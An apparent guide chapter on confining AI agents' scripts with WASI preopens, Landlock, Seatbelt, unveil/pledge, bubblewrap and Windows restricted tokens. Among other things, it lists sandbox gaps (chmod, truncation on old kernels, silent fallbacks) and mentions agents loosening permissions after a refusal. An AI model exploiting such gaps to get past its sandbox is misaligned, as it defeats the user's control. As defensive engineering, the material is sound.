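WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, uses the same idea but hides most of it from Python. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A runtime such as Wasmtime, called the host, translates the program, called the guest, into machine code. The guest has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the host provides. WASI's *Security* explains that the guest starts with no access to the outside world and that the host grants each resource explicitly.

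Before the guest starts, the host opens some directories and passes in their descriptors. WASI calls these preopened directories. All file operations take a directory descriptor and a relative path. WASI models its lookup rules partly on Capsicum's. The host refuses absolute paths and any path that steps outside the directory, even if the path would end up back inside, because success or failure would reveal which outside directories exist. It checks symbolic links when the guest uses them rather than at creation, since other programs may change the directory in the meantime.

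Programs compiled for WASI can still use ordinary-looking paths. edadma's *Preopens*, part of the documentation for a WebAssembly runtime, explains how. Each preopened directory has a name, such as `/data`, and the guest's C library builds a table of these names when the program starts. When Python calls `open("/data/march.csv")`, the library finds the descriptor for `/data` and passes the host that descriptor and the relative path `march.csv`, so the host never receives an absolute path.

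Ana could therefore preopen her sales folder as `/data`, her results folder as `/out` and Python's standard library as `/lib`. Wasmtime's Python package does this with `preopen_dir`, which according to Tessl takes the real path, the path visible to the guest and the access permissions. Imports then work at any time because CPython finds its modules under `/lib` as usual.

The convenience brings back part of the confused deputy problem. The C library chooses a descriptor by matching names, so a script that takes a full path from a spreadsheet cell can again write to the audit log if the log's directory is also preopened. It is safer to give preopened directories names that don't overlap. Wasmtime's *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* reports a case where a host preopened directories as both `/` and `/lib`, and two ways of opening the same apparent path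 reached different files.

### Running Python under WASI in 2026

The main gain for sandboxing is that CPython no longer has to be trusted. A script can use introspection, crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory, but this all happens inside the guest's memory and doesn't create a descriptor for Ana's key. The bugs that worried Stinner would still exist, but they would not be enough for an escape. WASI also works on operating systems without Capsicum, because the runtime enforces the limits.

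WASI's documentation calls this stronger than typical process isolation by an operating system, which is fair when the comparison is with an ordinary process that has all its user's permissions. However, the runtime is itself such a process, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in it could gain access to everything the runtime can reach. As with Monty, the remedy is to have the kernel restrict the runtime.

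CPython has supported WASI since version 3.11. *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025) lists Python 3.13 and 3.14 as targeting WASI 0.1, the oldest version of the interface. CPython's developers skipped 0.2 for lack of time and plan to go straight to 0.3, released on June 11, 2026. Until they support 0.3, CPython's WASI build has no network sockets, which limits some scripts but is a useful extra restriction for Ana's plot.

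Native packages are the biggest loss. Developers normally distribute Python packages as wheels, archives that an installer such as pip can unpack. A wheel with native code contains libraries that Python loads while it is running. Cannon noted in a 2025 discussion, *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*, that WASI lacked this kind of loading, so pip could not use such wheels as they were. Developers also have to compile each library with a matching version of WASI's development kit, because different versions are incompatible. A standard label for WASI wheels was still on the to-do list in March 2026, according to snarky.ca's *State of WASI support for CPython*. Packages written entirely in Python are much easier to use. Ana's script could import `csv` and define its own classes, which is more than Monty allows, but Matplotlib depends on native code and would need a specially built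 interpreter.

Threads are also missing. Cannon expected some form of them in WASI 0.3.1. Rust has experimental support for cooperative threads, which take turns running, when compiling to WebAssembly, and its developers intend to enable it by default by the end of 2026. Cooperative threads would let more existing code run but would not spread work over several processor cores. WASI's *Releases* still lists native threads as an early proposal, so CPython's free-threaded build, which runs Python code on several cores at once, has to wait for them.

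Speed is a smaller concern for many agent scripts. CPython usually runs more slowly as WebAssembly than as a native program, partly because the runtime has to keep every memory access within the guest's own block of memory. The difference hardly matters for a script that adds up a few thousand sales figures. The missing native packages slow heavy numerical work much more than WebAssembly does, since the same calculation in plain Python can take many times longer.

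### Linux's openat2

Linux has no equivalent of capability mode, but it has adopted Capsicum's way of looking up paths. Since Linux 5.6, the `openat2` system call has had a `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option, which makes the kernel reject a path if any part of it leads outside the starting directory, including through a symbolic link. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, FreeBSD's equivalent option now behaves the same way, but it had a security bug in an earlier FreeBSD version.

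`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is for programs that handle untrusted file names. In the text of a patch for the feature, Sarai gives archive extraction as an example. An archive may contain a file named `../../.bashrc`, and a program that joined this name to the output directory's path could overwrite a file in the user's home directory. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel rejects the path. If another process moves directories during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside the output directory, the call fails and the program can try again. The host program of a WASI runtime can also use the option to serve its guest's file requests.

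But `RESOLVE_BENEATH` applies to a single call, and only if the program making the call sets it. The agent's script could call `open()` with the path of Ana's key, and the kernel would apply only the usual permission check. A seccomp filter can't require the option, because `openat2` receives its options through a pointer and the filter can't read the memory it points to. To confine the script itself on Linux, the kernel has to attach the restriction to the process, so that it applies to every call the script uses to open a file.

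## Path rules in the Linux kernel: Landlock

Landlock is the Linux feature that attaches file restrictions to a process. It has been in the kernel since version 5.13, and any program can use it without administrator rights. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), the kernel's documentation for the feature, gives its goal as restricting ambient rights, such as global file system access, for a set of processes. Landlock is a Linux Security Module, which is kernel code that adds checks to the ordinary ones, so it can only narrow the access that the permission bits allow.

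Because Landlock uses path rules, `import csv` works as usual if a rule covers Python's library directory, without the workarounds that Capsicum needs.

### Three system calls

Suppose Ana is back on her Linux laptop and wants the same restrictions she had under Capsicum, where the script could read files in `sales` and write to `results`. Python also needs to read its own program file and libraries, which are mostly under `/usr`. A small trusted launcher written in C can set up the restrictions and then start Python.

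The launcher first creates a ruleset, a kernel object that will hold the rules:

```c
struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = { .handled_access_fs = ALL_FS };
int ruleset = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);
```

`ALL_FS` stands for a list of rights joined with `|`. Each right covers one kind of file action and has a name such as `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE`, or `READ_FILE` for short. The newest kernels have 17 rights, which cover reading, writing and executing files, listing directories, and creating and deleting several types of file. They also cover truncation (cutting a file short or emptying it), moves between directories, commands to devices, and connections to sockets that have a path. The ruleset handles the rights that the launcher lists here, and the kernel will refuse them wherever no rule grants them. The call returns a file descriptor for the ruleset.

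The second call adds a rule:

```c
struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
    .parent_fd = open("/home/ana/sales", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE |
                      LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR,
};
landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0);
close(rule.parent_fd);
```

The launcher identifies the directory by a descriptor instead of a path. The `O_PATH` flag produces a descriptor that marks a place in the file system without opening its contents. The rule applies to that directory and everything beneath it, including files added later. A rule can also cover a single file, but it can then grant only rights that apply to files. ManKier's *landlock*, a copy of the Linux manual page, states that a rule may grant only rights that the ruleset handles.

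The launcher makes this call once for each directory:

| Directory | Rights granted |
|---|---|
| `/usr` | read files, list directories, execute |
| `/home/ana/sales` | read files, list directories |
| `/home/ana/results` | read files, list directories, write, truncate, create ordinary files |

A working policy for Python usually needs a few more entries, but these are enough to show the mechanism. Nothing has changed for the launcher yet, because the kernel has only stored the rules. The last step enforces them:

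```c
prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(ruleset, 0);
```

The first line turns on `no_new_privs`, a kernel setting that Landlock requires of ordinary processes. Some Unix programs, such as `sudo`, run with the identity of the file's owner instead of the caller's. With `no_new_privs` on, a process and its children can't gain privileges by starting such a program. A process that already has administrator privileges may skip the setting, but Salaün warns against it because a confined process could then start a privileged program under restrictions that the program doesn't expect, turning it into a confused deputy. Linux 7.3 combined the two lines with a new flag that makes `landlock_restrict_self` turn on `no_new_privs` itself, and only if the enforcement succeeds (Salaün, *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, 2026).

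From here on, the restrictions apply to the calling thread (one line of execution within a process) and everything it starts, and they cannot be removed. The launcher has only one thread, so it can now start Python. As with `cap_enter()`, real code has to check that every call succeeded.

### Why the launcher has to list the handled rights

The list of handled rights looks redundant. The kernel could refuse everything that no rule grants, as allow lists normally work.

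A Landlock ruleset blocks only the actions that its developer listed as handled and presumably tested. Salaün says the purpose of this design is to ensure that a system update does not make an existing sandbox stricter. The kernel's set of rights grows over time, and a program can only list the rights that existed when its developer wrote it. Truncation, for example, became a right in Linux 6.2, so a sandbox written for Linux 5.19 could not grant it. If Linux 6.2 had refused truncation by default, upgrading the kernel would have broken any program that used such a sandbox and overwrote its own files.

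However, any right missing from the list stays unrestricted, whether the developer forgot it or it didn't exist yet. Landlock therefore uses an allow list for paths but a deny list for actions, so it shares the weakness that Stinner pointed out in audit events. This weakness is less serious than with audit hooks because Landlock defines few rights and has included the main ones for reading and writing from the start. Still, a launcher for untrusted code should handle every file right it can and then grant back those the script needs.

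### The decision rule

Each successful call to `landlock_restrict_self` adds a set of rules, called a layer, to any layers the process already has. When the process tries to use a file, the kernel checks each layer separately.

Let *q* be the set of rights that the request needs. For a given layer, let *H* be the rights it handles, and let *G* be all the rights that its rules grant on the file itself or on any directory above it. The layer permits the request if

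(*q* ∩ *H*) ⊆ *G*

A layer ignores the rights it doesn't handle and permits a request if its rules grant all the other rights the request needs. The kernel allows the request only if every layer permits it and the ordinary permission checks and any other security modules also allow it.

The rights in *q* depend on the call. Python's `open(path)` needs `READ_FILE`. With mode `"w"`, it needs `WRITE_FILE`, plus `TRUNCATE` if the file exists or `MAKE_REG`, the right to create an ordinary file, if it doesn't. For Ana's SSH key, *q* contains only `READ_FILE`. The launcher's layer handles that right but has no rule on the key, on `.ssh`, or on any directory above it, so *G* is empty and the call fails with `PermissionError`.

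Suppose a different script only has to print a total. Trusted setup code in the Python process imports the modules the script needs, then adds a second layer that removes write access and access to `/usr`. The second layer handles the same rights as the first, and its only rules grant `READ_FILE` and `READ_DIR` on `sales` and `results`.

| Request | *q* | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
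| read `sales/march.csv` | `READ_FILE` | permits | permits | allowed |
| overwrite `results/plot.png` | `WRITE_FILE`, `TRUNCATE` | permits | grants only reading there | refused |
| import a module from `/usr` | `READ_FILE` | permits | has no rule there | refused |
| read the SSH key | `READ_FILE` | has no rule there | has no rule there | refused |

If the second layer had granted reading on the whole of `/home/ana`, the last row would be the same, because the first layer would still block the access. A second layer therefore can't widen the access the first one allows, even if its rules were written carelessly or with hostile intent.

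Under this rule, omitting a right from the setup code can leave a gap. Suppose the second layer handles `WRITE_FILE` but not `TRUNCATE`. A Unix program can open a file for reading and empty it in the same call, which makes *q* `READ_FILE` and `TRUNCATE`. The second layer grants `READ_FILE` and ignores `TRUNCATE`, and the first layer grants both in `results`. The call succeeds, and the script empties a file in a folder that was meant to be read-only. On some file systems, a program with `WRITE_FILE` can also shorten a file without `TRUNCATE`. Salaün strongly recommends granting the two rights together or not at all.

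The setup code needs no rules if its only purpose is to prevent writing. If a ruleset handles the rights for writing, truncating, creating and deleting but contains no rules, *G* is empty everywhere, so Landlock blocks those actions on the whole file system and leaves read access unchanged.

Moving a file between directories is the one exception to the formula. Landlock identifies a file by the directories above it, so a move can change the file's rights. Every layer therefore refuses such moves by default, even if its ruleset doesn't handle `REFER`, the right that covers them. To permit a move, a layer has to grant `REFER` on both directories, the right to create that type of file in the destination, and the right to remove it from the source. The file also must not gain rights by moving. If Ana's launcher granted all of these rights, the script could move a file from `results` into `sales`,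 where it would lose write access to the file, but it couldn't move a file from `sales` into `results`, because it would gain write access. Capsicum has no such check, so moving a file there can make it readable.

When a move would add rights, the kernel returns `EXDEV`, the same error programs get when they try to move a file to a different disk. Many programs respond by copying the file and deleting the original, and the kernel checks each step under the usual formula.

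### Files that are already open

As with ordinary permission bits, the kernel checks read and write access when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write. A descriptor opened before `landlock_restrict_self` therefore keeps working, even if no rule covers the file. As under Capsicum, the launcher should close every descriptor that Python doesn't need.

Truncation and device commands work slightly differently because a process can request either one long after opening a file. The kernel decides whether to permit them when the process opens the file, and records the decision with the descriptor. A process can therefore have two descriptors for one file, a fully usable one opened before the restriction and a limited one opened after it. If the process passes a descriptor to another process, the recorded limits still apply, even if the other process has no Landlock restrictions.

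This is close to how a capability works, though with far fewer separate rights than Capsicum has. A policy author can therefore have trusted code open one file from a private directory and leave the descriptor open for the script, without adding a rule for the directory.

### A forbidden folder inside a permitted one

Landlock rules can only grant rights. Suppose Ana wants the script to read everything in the `sales` folder except its `payroll` subfolder. A rule that grants read access to `sales` also covers `payroll`, and no other rule can take that access away. Adding a new layer doesn't help directly, because its rules can only grant rights too.

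The simplest workaround is to move `payroll` somewhere else. If Ana can't do that, the launcher can go through the contents of `sales` when it starts and add a separate rule for each file and folder except `payroll`. But a file added directly to `sales` later has no rule, so the script can't open it until the launcher runs again. The script also can't list `sales` itself. Granting `READ_DIR` on `sales` would fix that, but the right extends to subfolders, so the script could also see the names of the payroll files, which may be sensitive, though it couldn't read the files.

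Salaün also advises granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible. For example, read access to `~/doc` and write access to `~/tmp` is better than read access to the whole home directory and write access to `~/tmp`. The policy grants less, and each folder's rights don't depend on its location, which makes it easier to move. This advice suits agents well because programs keep adding hidden folders that contain passwords and tokens to the home directory. A policy that allowed access to everything there except a list of secrets would soon be out of date, even if Landlock supported such exceptions.

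### Interface versions

Landlock has gained features since 2021, numbered by application binary interface (ABI) version. Many descriptions of Landlock predate versions 10 to 12.

| ABI version | Linux version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | 13 rights for reading, writing, executing, listing, creating and deleting |
| 2 | 5.19 | moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | truncating files |
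| 4 | 6.7 | TCP network connections, by port number |
| 5 | 6.10 | commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | signals to other processes, and Unix sockets that have no path |
| 7 | 6.15 | control over the logging of refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | enforcement on all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | connections to Unix sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP network traffic, and muting of chosen log entries |
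| 11 | 7.3 | turning on `no_new_privs` as part of enforcement |
| 12 | 7.4 (in testing) | use of Linux's root privileges and of namespaces |

The first six rows follow ManKier's table. For the others, the Landlock project's fifth newsletter links the new logs to Linux 6.15. Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.0-rc1* (2026) and *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) contain the features of versions 8 and 9. Cervesato's *landlock08* (2026), a patch for a kernel test suite, dates version 10 to Linux 7.2. Version 12 appears in the October 2026 documentation, but Linux 7.3 came out on October 18 without it, so it should arrive with Linux 7.4. According to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), that release is due around December 20, and Linux 7.3 will probably be this year's long-term kernel. Many servers are therefore likely to stay on version 11 for years.

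A program should query the kernel for its Landlock ABI version rather than infer it from the Linux version because, according to ManKier, distributors sometimes add newer features to older kernels. A recent kernel may also lack working Landlock because it was built without the feature or because the boot settings don't enable it. The call `landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0, LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION)` returns the ABI version, or fails with `ENOSYS` if the kernel doesn't include Landlock and `EOPNOTSUPP` if Landlock is disabled.

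The logs help in writing a policy because they record which accesses the kernel refused. The newsletter recommends running sandboxed programs on Linux 6.15, reading the logs and updating the policy. By default, however, the kernel stops logging refusals when the restricted process switches to a different program. Ana's launcher does this when it starts Python, so it has to pass the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` for the script's refusals to be logged. With untrusted code, a person should also read each refusal before adding a rule for it, since the policy may have left out something the script needs, such as a font directory, or correctly blocked an attempt to open an SSH key.

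### Best effort or refusal

A launcher that runs on many machines will run on some old kernels. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the ABI version, drops the rights that the kernel doesn't support and enforces the others. If Landlock is missing, the sample code in the documentation prints a message and returns normally. ManKier's version does the same, with a comment that describes doing nothing as a graceful fallback.

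Salaün argues that developers don't know which kernel their users have and should protect them as far as that kernel permits. This is right for a program like a file compressor, because its users will run it with or without a sandbox, so a partial one is better than none. Salaün similarly warns that a program that switches off its sandbox because of an unfixed Landlock bug may leave the system less secure.

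The argument doesn't apply to untrusted code, because a launcher can refuse to run it. Suppose Ana's laptop has Linux 6.1, which supports Landlock ABI version 2. In best-effort mode, her launcher drops the `TRUNCATE` right, which that kernel doesn't support, and enforces the rest. The script can't read or write to her tax return, but it can still empty the file because Landlock doesn't restrict truncation on that kernel. Ana gets no warning, since the launcher starts normally, the plot appears, and a quick test that tries to read a forbidden file passes because Landlock blocks the read.

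A launcher for untrusted code should therefore set a minimum version and stop if the kernel falls short:

```c
int abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
                                  LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 3) {
    fprintf(stderr, "Landlock is missing, disabled or too old\n");
    exit(1);
}
```

Errors are negative numbers, so the test catches them too. Version 3 is the lowest sensible minimum for protecting files, because earlier versions can't prevent truncation. A launcher that also relies on Landlock to keep the script away from other programs' sockets needs at least version 9. Above the minimum, best effort is reasonable again, so the launcher can use newer protections wherever they exist.

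If the sandbox refuses to start, some users will run the agent without one, which is worse than a partial sandbox. An error message that includes the fix reduces this risk. If Landlock is disabled, the fix may be one change to the boot settings and a restart.

Version 1 is awkward under either policy because it blocks moving files between directories, and no rule can permit it. According to ManKier, Landlock therefore can't restrict a program that depends on such moves at all on that version.

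Protection can also be weaker than expected on a new kernel. A program gets only the protections it requests, so a launcher written for version 3 restricts only the file rights in version 3, even on Linux 7.3. ManKier's sample code, for example, lists the right for device commands among those to handle, but later caps the version at 3, which removes that right on every kernel. A developer who copies the sample leaves device commands unrestricted without noticing.

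The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, shows how a silent fallback can help an attacker. The tool's main maintainer added a Landlock sandbox in version 5.6.0. According to another Landlock newsletter, a second maintainer, who had spent more than two years earning trust, planted the backdoor in February 2024. The malicious changes sabotaged the configuration check for Landlock, which disabled the sandbox, but the program still built and compressed files. The newsletter presents the sabotage as a sign that Landlock hinders attackers, which is plausible, though the attacker may simply have been thorough. If the build had stopped when it couldn't find Landlock, this change would have been much harder to hide.

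### File actions that Landlock doesn't restrict

Landlock has no access right for some file actions, so no ruleset can handle them and the formula never applies. Salaün lists nine families of system calls for such actions. Only the ordinary Unix checks limit these calls, and the script passes those checks for nearly everything Ana owns.

| System calls | What the script can still do | Main risk |
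|---|---|---|
| `stat` | learn a file's size, owner and dates | secrecy |
| `access` | ask whether the permission bits would allow an access | secrecy |
| `chdir` | change its working directory, and so test whether a directory exists | secrecy, slight |
| `chmod` | change the permission bits of Ana's files | both |
| `chown` | change a file's group to another of Ana's groups, or its owner if running as root | both |
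| `setxattr` | change extended attributes, which are named pieces of data attached to a file | both |
| `utime` | change a file's dates | integrity |
| `flock` | lock a file it has open, so that other programs wait | availability |
| `fcntl` | lock an open file or change settings on its descriptor | availability |

`stat` leaks limited information. The script can't list a directory without `READ_DIR`, so it has to guess file names, and `stat` never reveals a file's contents. But many sensitive files have standard names, so a script could find out which cloud services Ana uses by checking for their configuration files. A file's size and modification date are sometimes revealing too.

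`access` can also mislead someone testing the sandbox. It checks the permission bits but not Landlock's rules, so `os.access` returns `True` for Ana's key even though `open` fails. A test should try to open the file.

The omission of `chmod` is the most serious, and an agent could run into it without hostile intent. Suppose the script tries to open a file that no rule covers, and Python reports "Permission denied". People often respond to this message by loosening the file's permission bits and trying again, and a model may well write code that does the same. The kernel carries out the `chmod` because Ana owns the file. The second attempt to open the file still fails because Landlock has no rule for it, but the new permission bits remain after the script has finished. If the file is Ana's SSH key, other accounts on the laptop may now be able to read it, and her SSH program will probably refuse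 to use it until she restores the old permissions.

Extended attributes carry a similar risk, because Linux stores a file's access control list in one of them. They also let the script write small amounts of data outside `results`, where an unconfined program could read it. Build tools and some backup programs use a file's dates to decide whether it has changed, so if the script sets a false date, a backup can skip the file.

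The most complete remedy is to run the script under a separate user account that owns none of Ana's files. Ordinary permission checks then block `chmod`, `utime` and attribute changes on her files, and Landlock limits what the account can open. Ana has to set up access to `sales` and `results` for that account. `stat` still works wherever the account can search the directories, so she should also close her home directory to other accounts as far as she can.

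A seccomp filter is easier to add, since it can block `chmod` and its variants by system call number. But the filter can't read the path, just as it can't read the options of `openat2`, so it has to block the call for every path. This breaks some ordinary code, such as Python's `shutil.copy`, which sets the copy's permission bits to match the original's. Ana's plotting script would probably still run, but a script that unpacks archives or installs packages might not. Salaün expects later versions of Landlock to cover these actions, but the documentation for version 12 still lists all nine families as unrestricted.

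## Path restrictions on macOS, OpenBSD and Windows, and in containers

Landlock works only on Linux, and many agent tools there restrict paths in another way. macOS, OpenBSD and Windows have their own mechanisms, and Linux can also give a process a different view of the file system, as containers do. Python can still open files by name under all of these. They differ mainly in where they store the rules and how they handle a forbidden path.

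### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandbox in the macOS kernel. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, which documents the browser's own use of it, explains that a process confines itself with a policy, a small program listing what the process and its children may use. Developers usually call this a profile. Suppose Ana has a Mac and wants a script to read her sales folder and none of her other files:

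```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(import "system.sb")
(allow process-fork process-exec*)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr") (subpath "/opt/homebrew"))
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/sales"))
```

The second line refuses everything that the rest of the profile does not allow. The `import` line adds Apple's own rules for things that most programs need, and the next line lets Python start. `subpath` covers a directory and everything beneath it. This Mac keeps Python in `/opt/homebrew`, and a working profile may need a few more system folders. Ana saves the profile as `sales.sb` and runs:

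```
sandbox-exec -f sales.sb /opt/homebrew/bin/python3 /Users/ana/sales/total.py
```

`sandbox-exec` applies the profile to its own process and then runs Python in that process, so the kernel enforces the rules on the script. As with Landlock, child processes inherit the restrictions. Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010) states that the kernel generally checks access only when a process acquires a resource, so a file descriptor opened before the profile was applied keeps working.

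`(deny default)` blocks any action or path that the profile doesn't allow, whereas a Landlock ruleset restricts only the actions its developer listed. Seatbelt has separate operations for reading a file's metadata and for changing its permission bits, so this profile also stops the script from running `chmod` on Ana's SSH key. The drawback is that a macOS update can make an old profile stricter, which Landlock's designers wanted to avoid.

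Seatbelt also has rules that take access away. When two rules conflict, the later one wins, so Ana can exclude the payroll folder by adding one line at the end:

```scheme
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/sales/payroll"))
```

Rules can contain patterns too. The code editor Cursor uses them to block writes to `.git/hooks` in any folder, as Haugland (2026) shows in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. The kernel checks the pattern at each access, so the rule also covers folders created later. Landstrip, an open-source sandbox launcher for coding agents, instead expands wildcards into a list of existing files when it compiles a Mac profile, so its wildcard denials miss new files.

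### A deprecated command in wide use

Apple's manual page *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017) marks the `sandbox-exec` command as deprecated, which means that Apple discourages its use and may eventually remove it. *SANDBOX_INIT(3)* also marks as deprecated the function that a program calls to sandbox itself. Both pages direct developers to App Sandbox, which Apple designed for applications from its store.

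App Sandbox is poorly suited to agents. According to Haugland, Cursor would have had to sign every program that an agent might run, and programs that the agent wrote or modified could then have inherited the trust that macOS places in Cursor. Cursor's developers chose Seatbelt instead. They also rejected containers, which would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory.

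Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) found that `sandbox-exec` still worked fully on macOS 15 in March 2026, without warnings, and that the system contained more than 100 of Apple's own Seatbelt profiles. OpenAI and Anthropic still used Seatbelt for their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in the second half of 2026. Apple is unlikely to remove a kernel mechanism that its own services need, but it could remove the command or change the profile language without much notice. A launcher should therefore stop if `sandbox-exec` fails, and its developer should test it on each new macOS version.

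Ana's profile lists what the script may read. Many Mac tools for agents instead allow reading almost everywhere and deny a few sensitive folders. A complete list of readable paths is hard to write, because Mac programs read frameworks, fonts, caches and settings from many places, and an agent may start any program. The developers of VETTO, another small sandbox for coding agents, give a second reason. They report that the linker crashes on macOS 13 to 15 when a profile splits its read rules among many paths.

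That can't be a general limit, since OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a restricted reading mode for Codex on macOS, with a curated set of system paths. Some of the crashes may have happened because the list of allowed paths lacked one that the linker needed. Broad reading is mostly a choice in favour of compatibility, and it leaves private files readable unless they are listed as exceptions. North Pole Security, a Mac security company, always denies reading `~/.ssh`, `~/.gnupg`, the Amazon cloud credentials file and the keychain folder. This protects Ana's SSH key, but untrusted code could still read her tax return.

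### unveil and pledge on OpenBSD

OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for its attention to security, has one system call for paths and another for actions. The first call to `unveil` hides the whole file system from the process except the path it names. Later calls expose more:

```c
unveil("/usr", "rx");
unveil("/home/ana/sales", "r");
unveil("/home/ana/sales/payroll", "");
unveil("/home/ana/results", "rwc");
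unveil(NULL, NULL);
```

The letters stand for reading, writing, executing, and creating or deleting. The rule for the most specific path applies, so the third line excludes `payroll` from the readable folder. The last line locks the list. If the script then tries to open Ana's SSH key, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. If it tries to write to a sales file, the kernel reports that permission is denied, because the path is visible but not writable. The rules also cover `chmod`, which Landlock doesn't.

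The companion call, `pledge`, limits what the process may do anywhere:

```c
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

Each word is a promise, which permits a group of related system calls. These four cover basic operations and reading, writing and creating files. The process has not promised `inet`, so it can't open network connections, or `fattr`, so it can't change files' permission bits or timestamps. By default the kernel kills a process that makes a system call outside its promises, whereas Landlock returns an error. The kernel would kill a Python script that calls `shutil.copy`, because that function needs `fattr`. Importing a native module needs another promise, `prot_exec`.

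OpenBSD designed `pledge` and `unveil` for programs that restrict themselves. When a process switches to a different program, the kernel normally discards the promises and the `unveil` list, so a launcher that calls `unveil` and then starts Python leaves the script unrestricted. To prevent this, the launcher has to pass promises for Python in the second argument of `pledge`, which also preserves the `unveil` list. Alternatively, a small extension module can call `pledge` and `unveil` inside Python before the script runs.

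### Mount namespaces, bubblewrap and containers

On Linux, a process's directory tree is made up of mounts, each of which attaches storage at a particular directory. A mount namespace is a separate set of mounts. A launcher can create a new namespace, build a tree in it from a few chosen directories and start Python there. It mostly uses bind mounts, which make an existing directory available at a second path, either writable or read-only.

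Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, does this without administrator rights:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/sales /home/ana/sales \
      --tmpfs /home/ana/sales/payroll \
      --bind /home/ana/results /home/ana/results \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev --unshare-pid \
      /usr/bin/python3 /home/ana/results/plot.py
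```

When the script tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel follows the path from the process's root directory. In this namespace, `/home/ana` is a nearly empty directory that bubblewrap created to hold `sales` and `results`. It contains no `.ssh`, so Python raises `FileNotFoundError`. The open fails because the key has no path in the namespace, not because a rule denied access. This brings the script closer to a process in Capsicum's capability mode, though the script can still use paths to reach everything in its tree.

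Leaving files out of the tree closes several of Landlock's gaps, because `stat` can't reveal their sizes and `chmod` can't change their permissions. In a read-only mount, the kernel refuses `chmod` even though Ana owns the files. The `--tmpfs` line mounts an empty temporary directory over `payroll` to hide its contents. VETTO hides secrets this way because Landlock can't exclude a folder inside a permitted one.

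The order of the mounts matters because a later mount covers whatever was already at that path. In Codex, according to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, bubblewrap first mounts the whole file system read-only, then the permitted folders as writable, then the protected subfolders read-only again. If the last two steps were swapped, the writable mounts would cover the read-only ones, leaving the protected subfolders writable.

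A mount also needs an existing path to attach to, so it is awkward to protect a file that doesn't exist yet. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox creates an empty read-only placeholder at such a path while a command runs and deletes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind, and later attempts to save settings there fail. Patterns are awkward too, because the launcher has to find the matching files before the command starts. Haugland calls this search the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox, which uses Landlock and hides ignored files with mounts. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a setting that limits how many levels deep Codex searches for files such as `.env`, so a file below that limit can remain readable.

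A missing file can also confuse the agent, because the error doesn't mention a sandbox. A model may treat the file as deleted and try to recreate it. Cursor's developers saw a similar problem with refusals in general, where the agent kept retrying the same command. After they changed the tool's output to name the restriction responsible, agents recovered much better.

Containers, such as Docker's, also use mount namespaces. The main difference is that a container's `/usr` usually comes from an image, a packaged file system with its own copy of Python, instead of from the host. Ana's folders are absent unless she mounts them. Mounting her whole home directory would expose the SSH key.

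Creating a mount namespace normally requires administrator rights. Bubblewrap avoids this requirement with a user namespace, in which an ordinary process has root's privileges over the namespace's own resources but gains none over the rest of the system. Some systems restrict user namespaces, and the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from working. Anthropic's fix is the better choice because it makes an exception for `bwrap` alone, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a command that lifts the restriction for every program. Bubblewrap can also fail inside a container that lacks the necessary privileges. Landlock needs no namespace, so it can still restrict a process there if the kernel supports it and the container's seccomp filter permits its system calls.

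### Restricted tokens and AppContainer on Windows

Windows gives each process an access token that contains the security identifiers (SIDs) of its user and groups. Every file and directory has an access list of what each SID may do, and Windows checks the token against that list. A script that Ana starts can therefore open her files, just as on Linux.

A restricted token makes Windows perform a second comparison with a separate list of SIDs. In a write-restricted token, this second check applies only to writing. The first Windows sandbox for Codex relied on it, as Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real user and adds it to the access list of the workspace, the folder where the agent works. The token's restricted list then contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone,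 the group of all users. A write succeeds only if Ana may make it and at least one SID on that list may too:

| File | Ana's own permission | Restricted list | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| `plot.png` in the workspace | yes | `sandbox-write` matches | allowed |
| her tax return | yes | nothing matches | refused |
| a file that Everyone may write | yes | Everyone matches | allowed |

The last row shows a gap in the protection, and OpenAI's *Windows* says that Codex warns about folders that the Everyone group can write to. Windows does not apply the second check to reads, so the script can still read anything that Ana can.

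Unlike Landlock's rules, these entries are stored in the access lists of Ana's real folders and remain there after the process ends. Wiesen notes that changing them can be slow for a large workspace, whereas on macOS Codex only has to generate a new profile. The lasting entries do little harm because no other program uses the SID.

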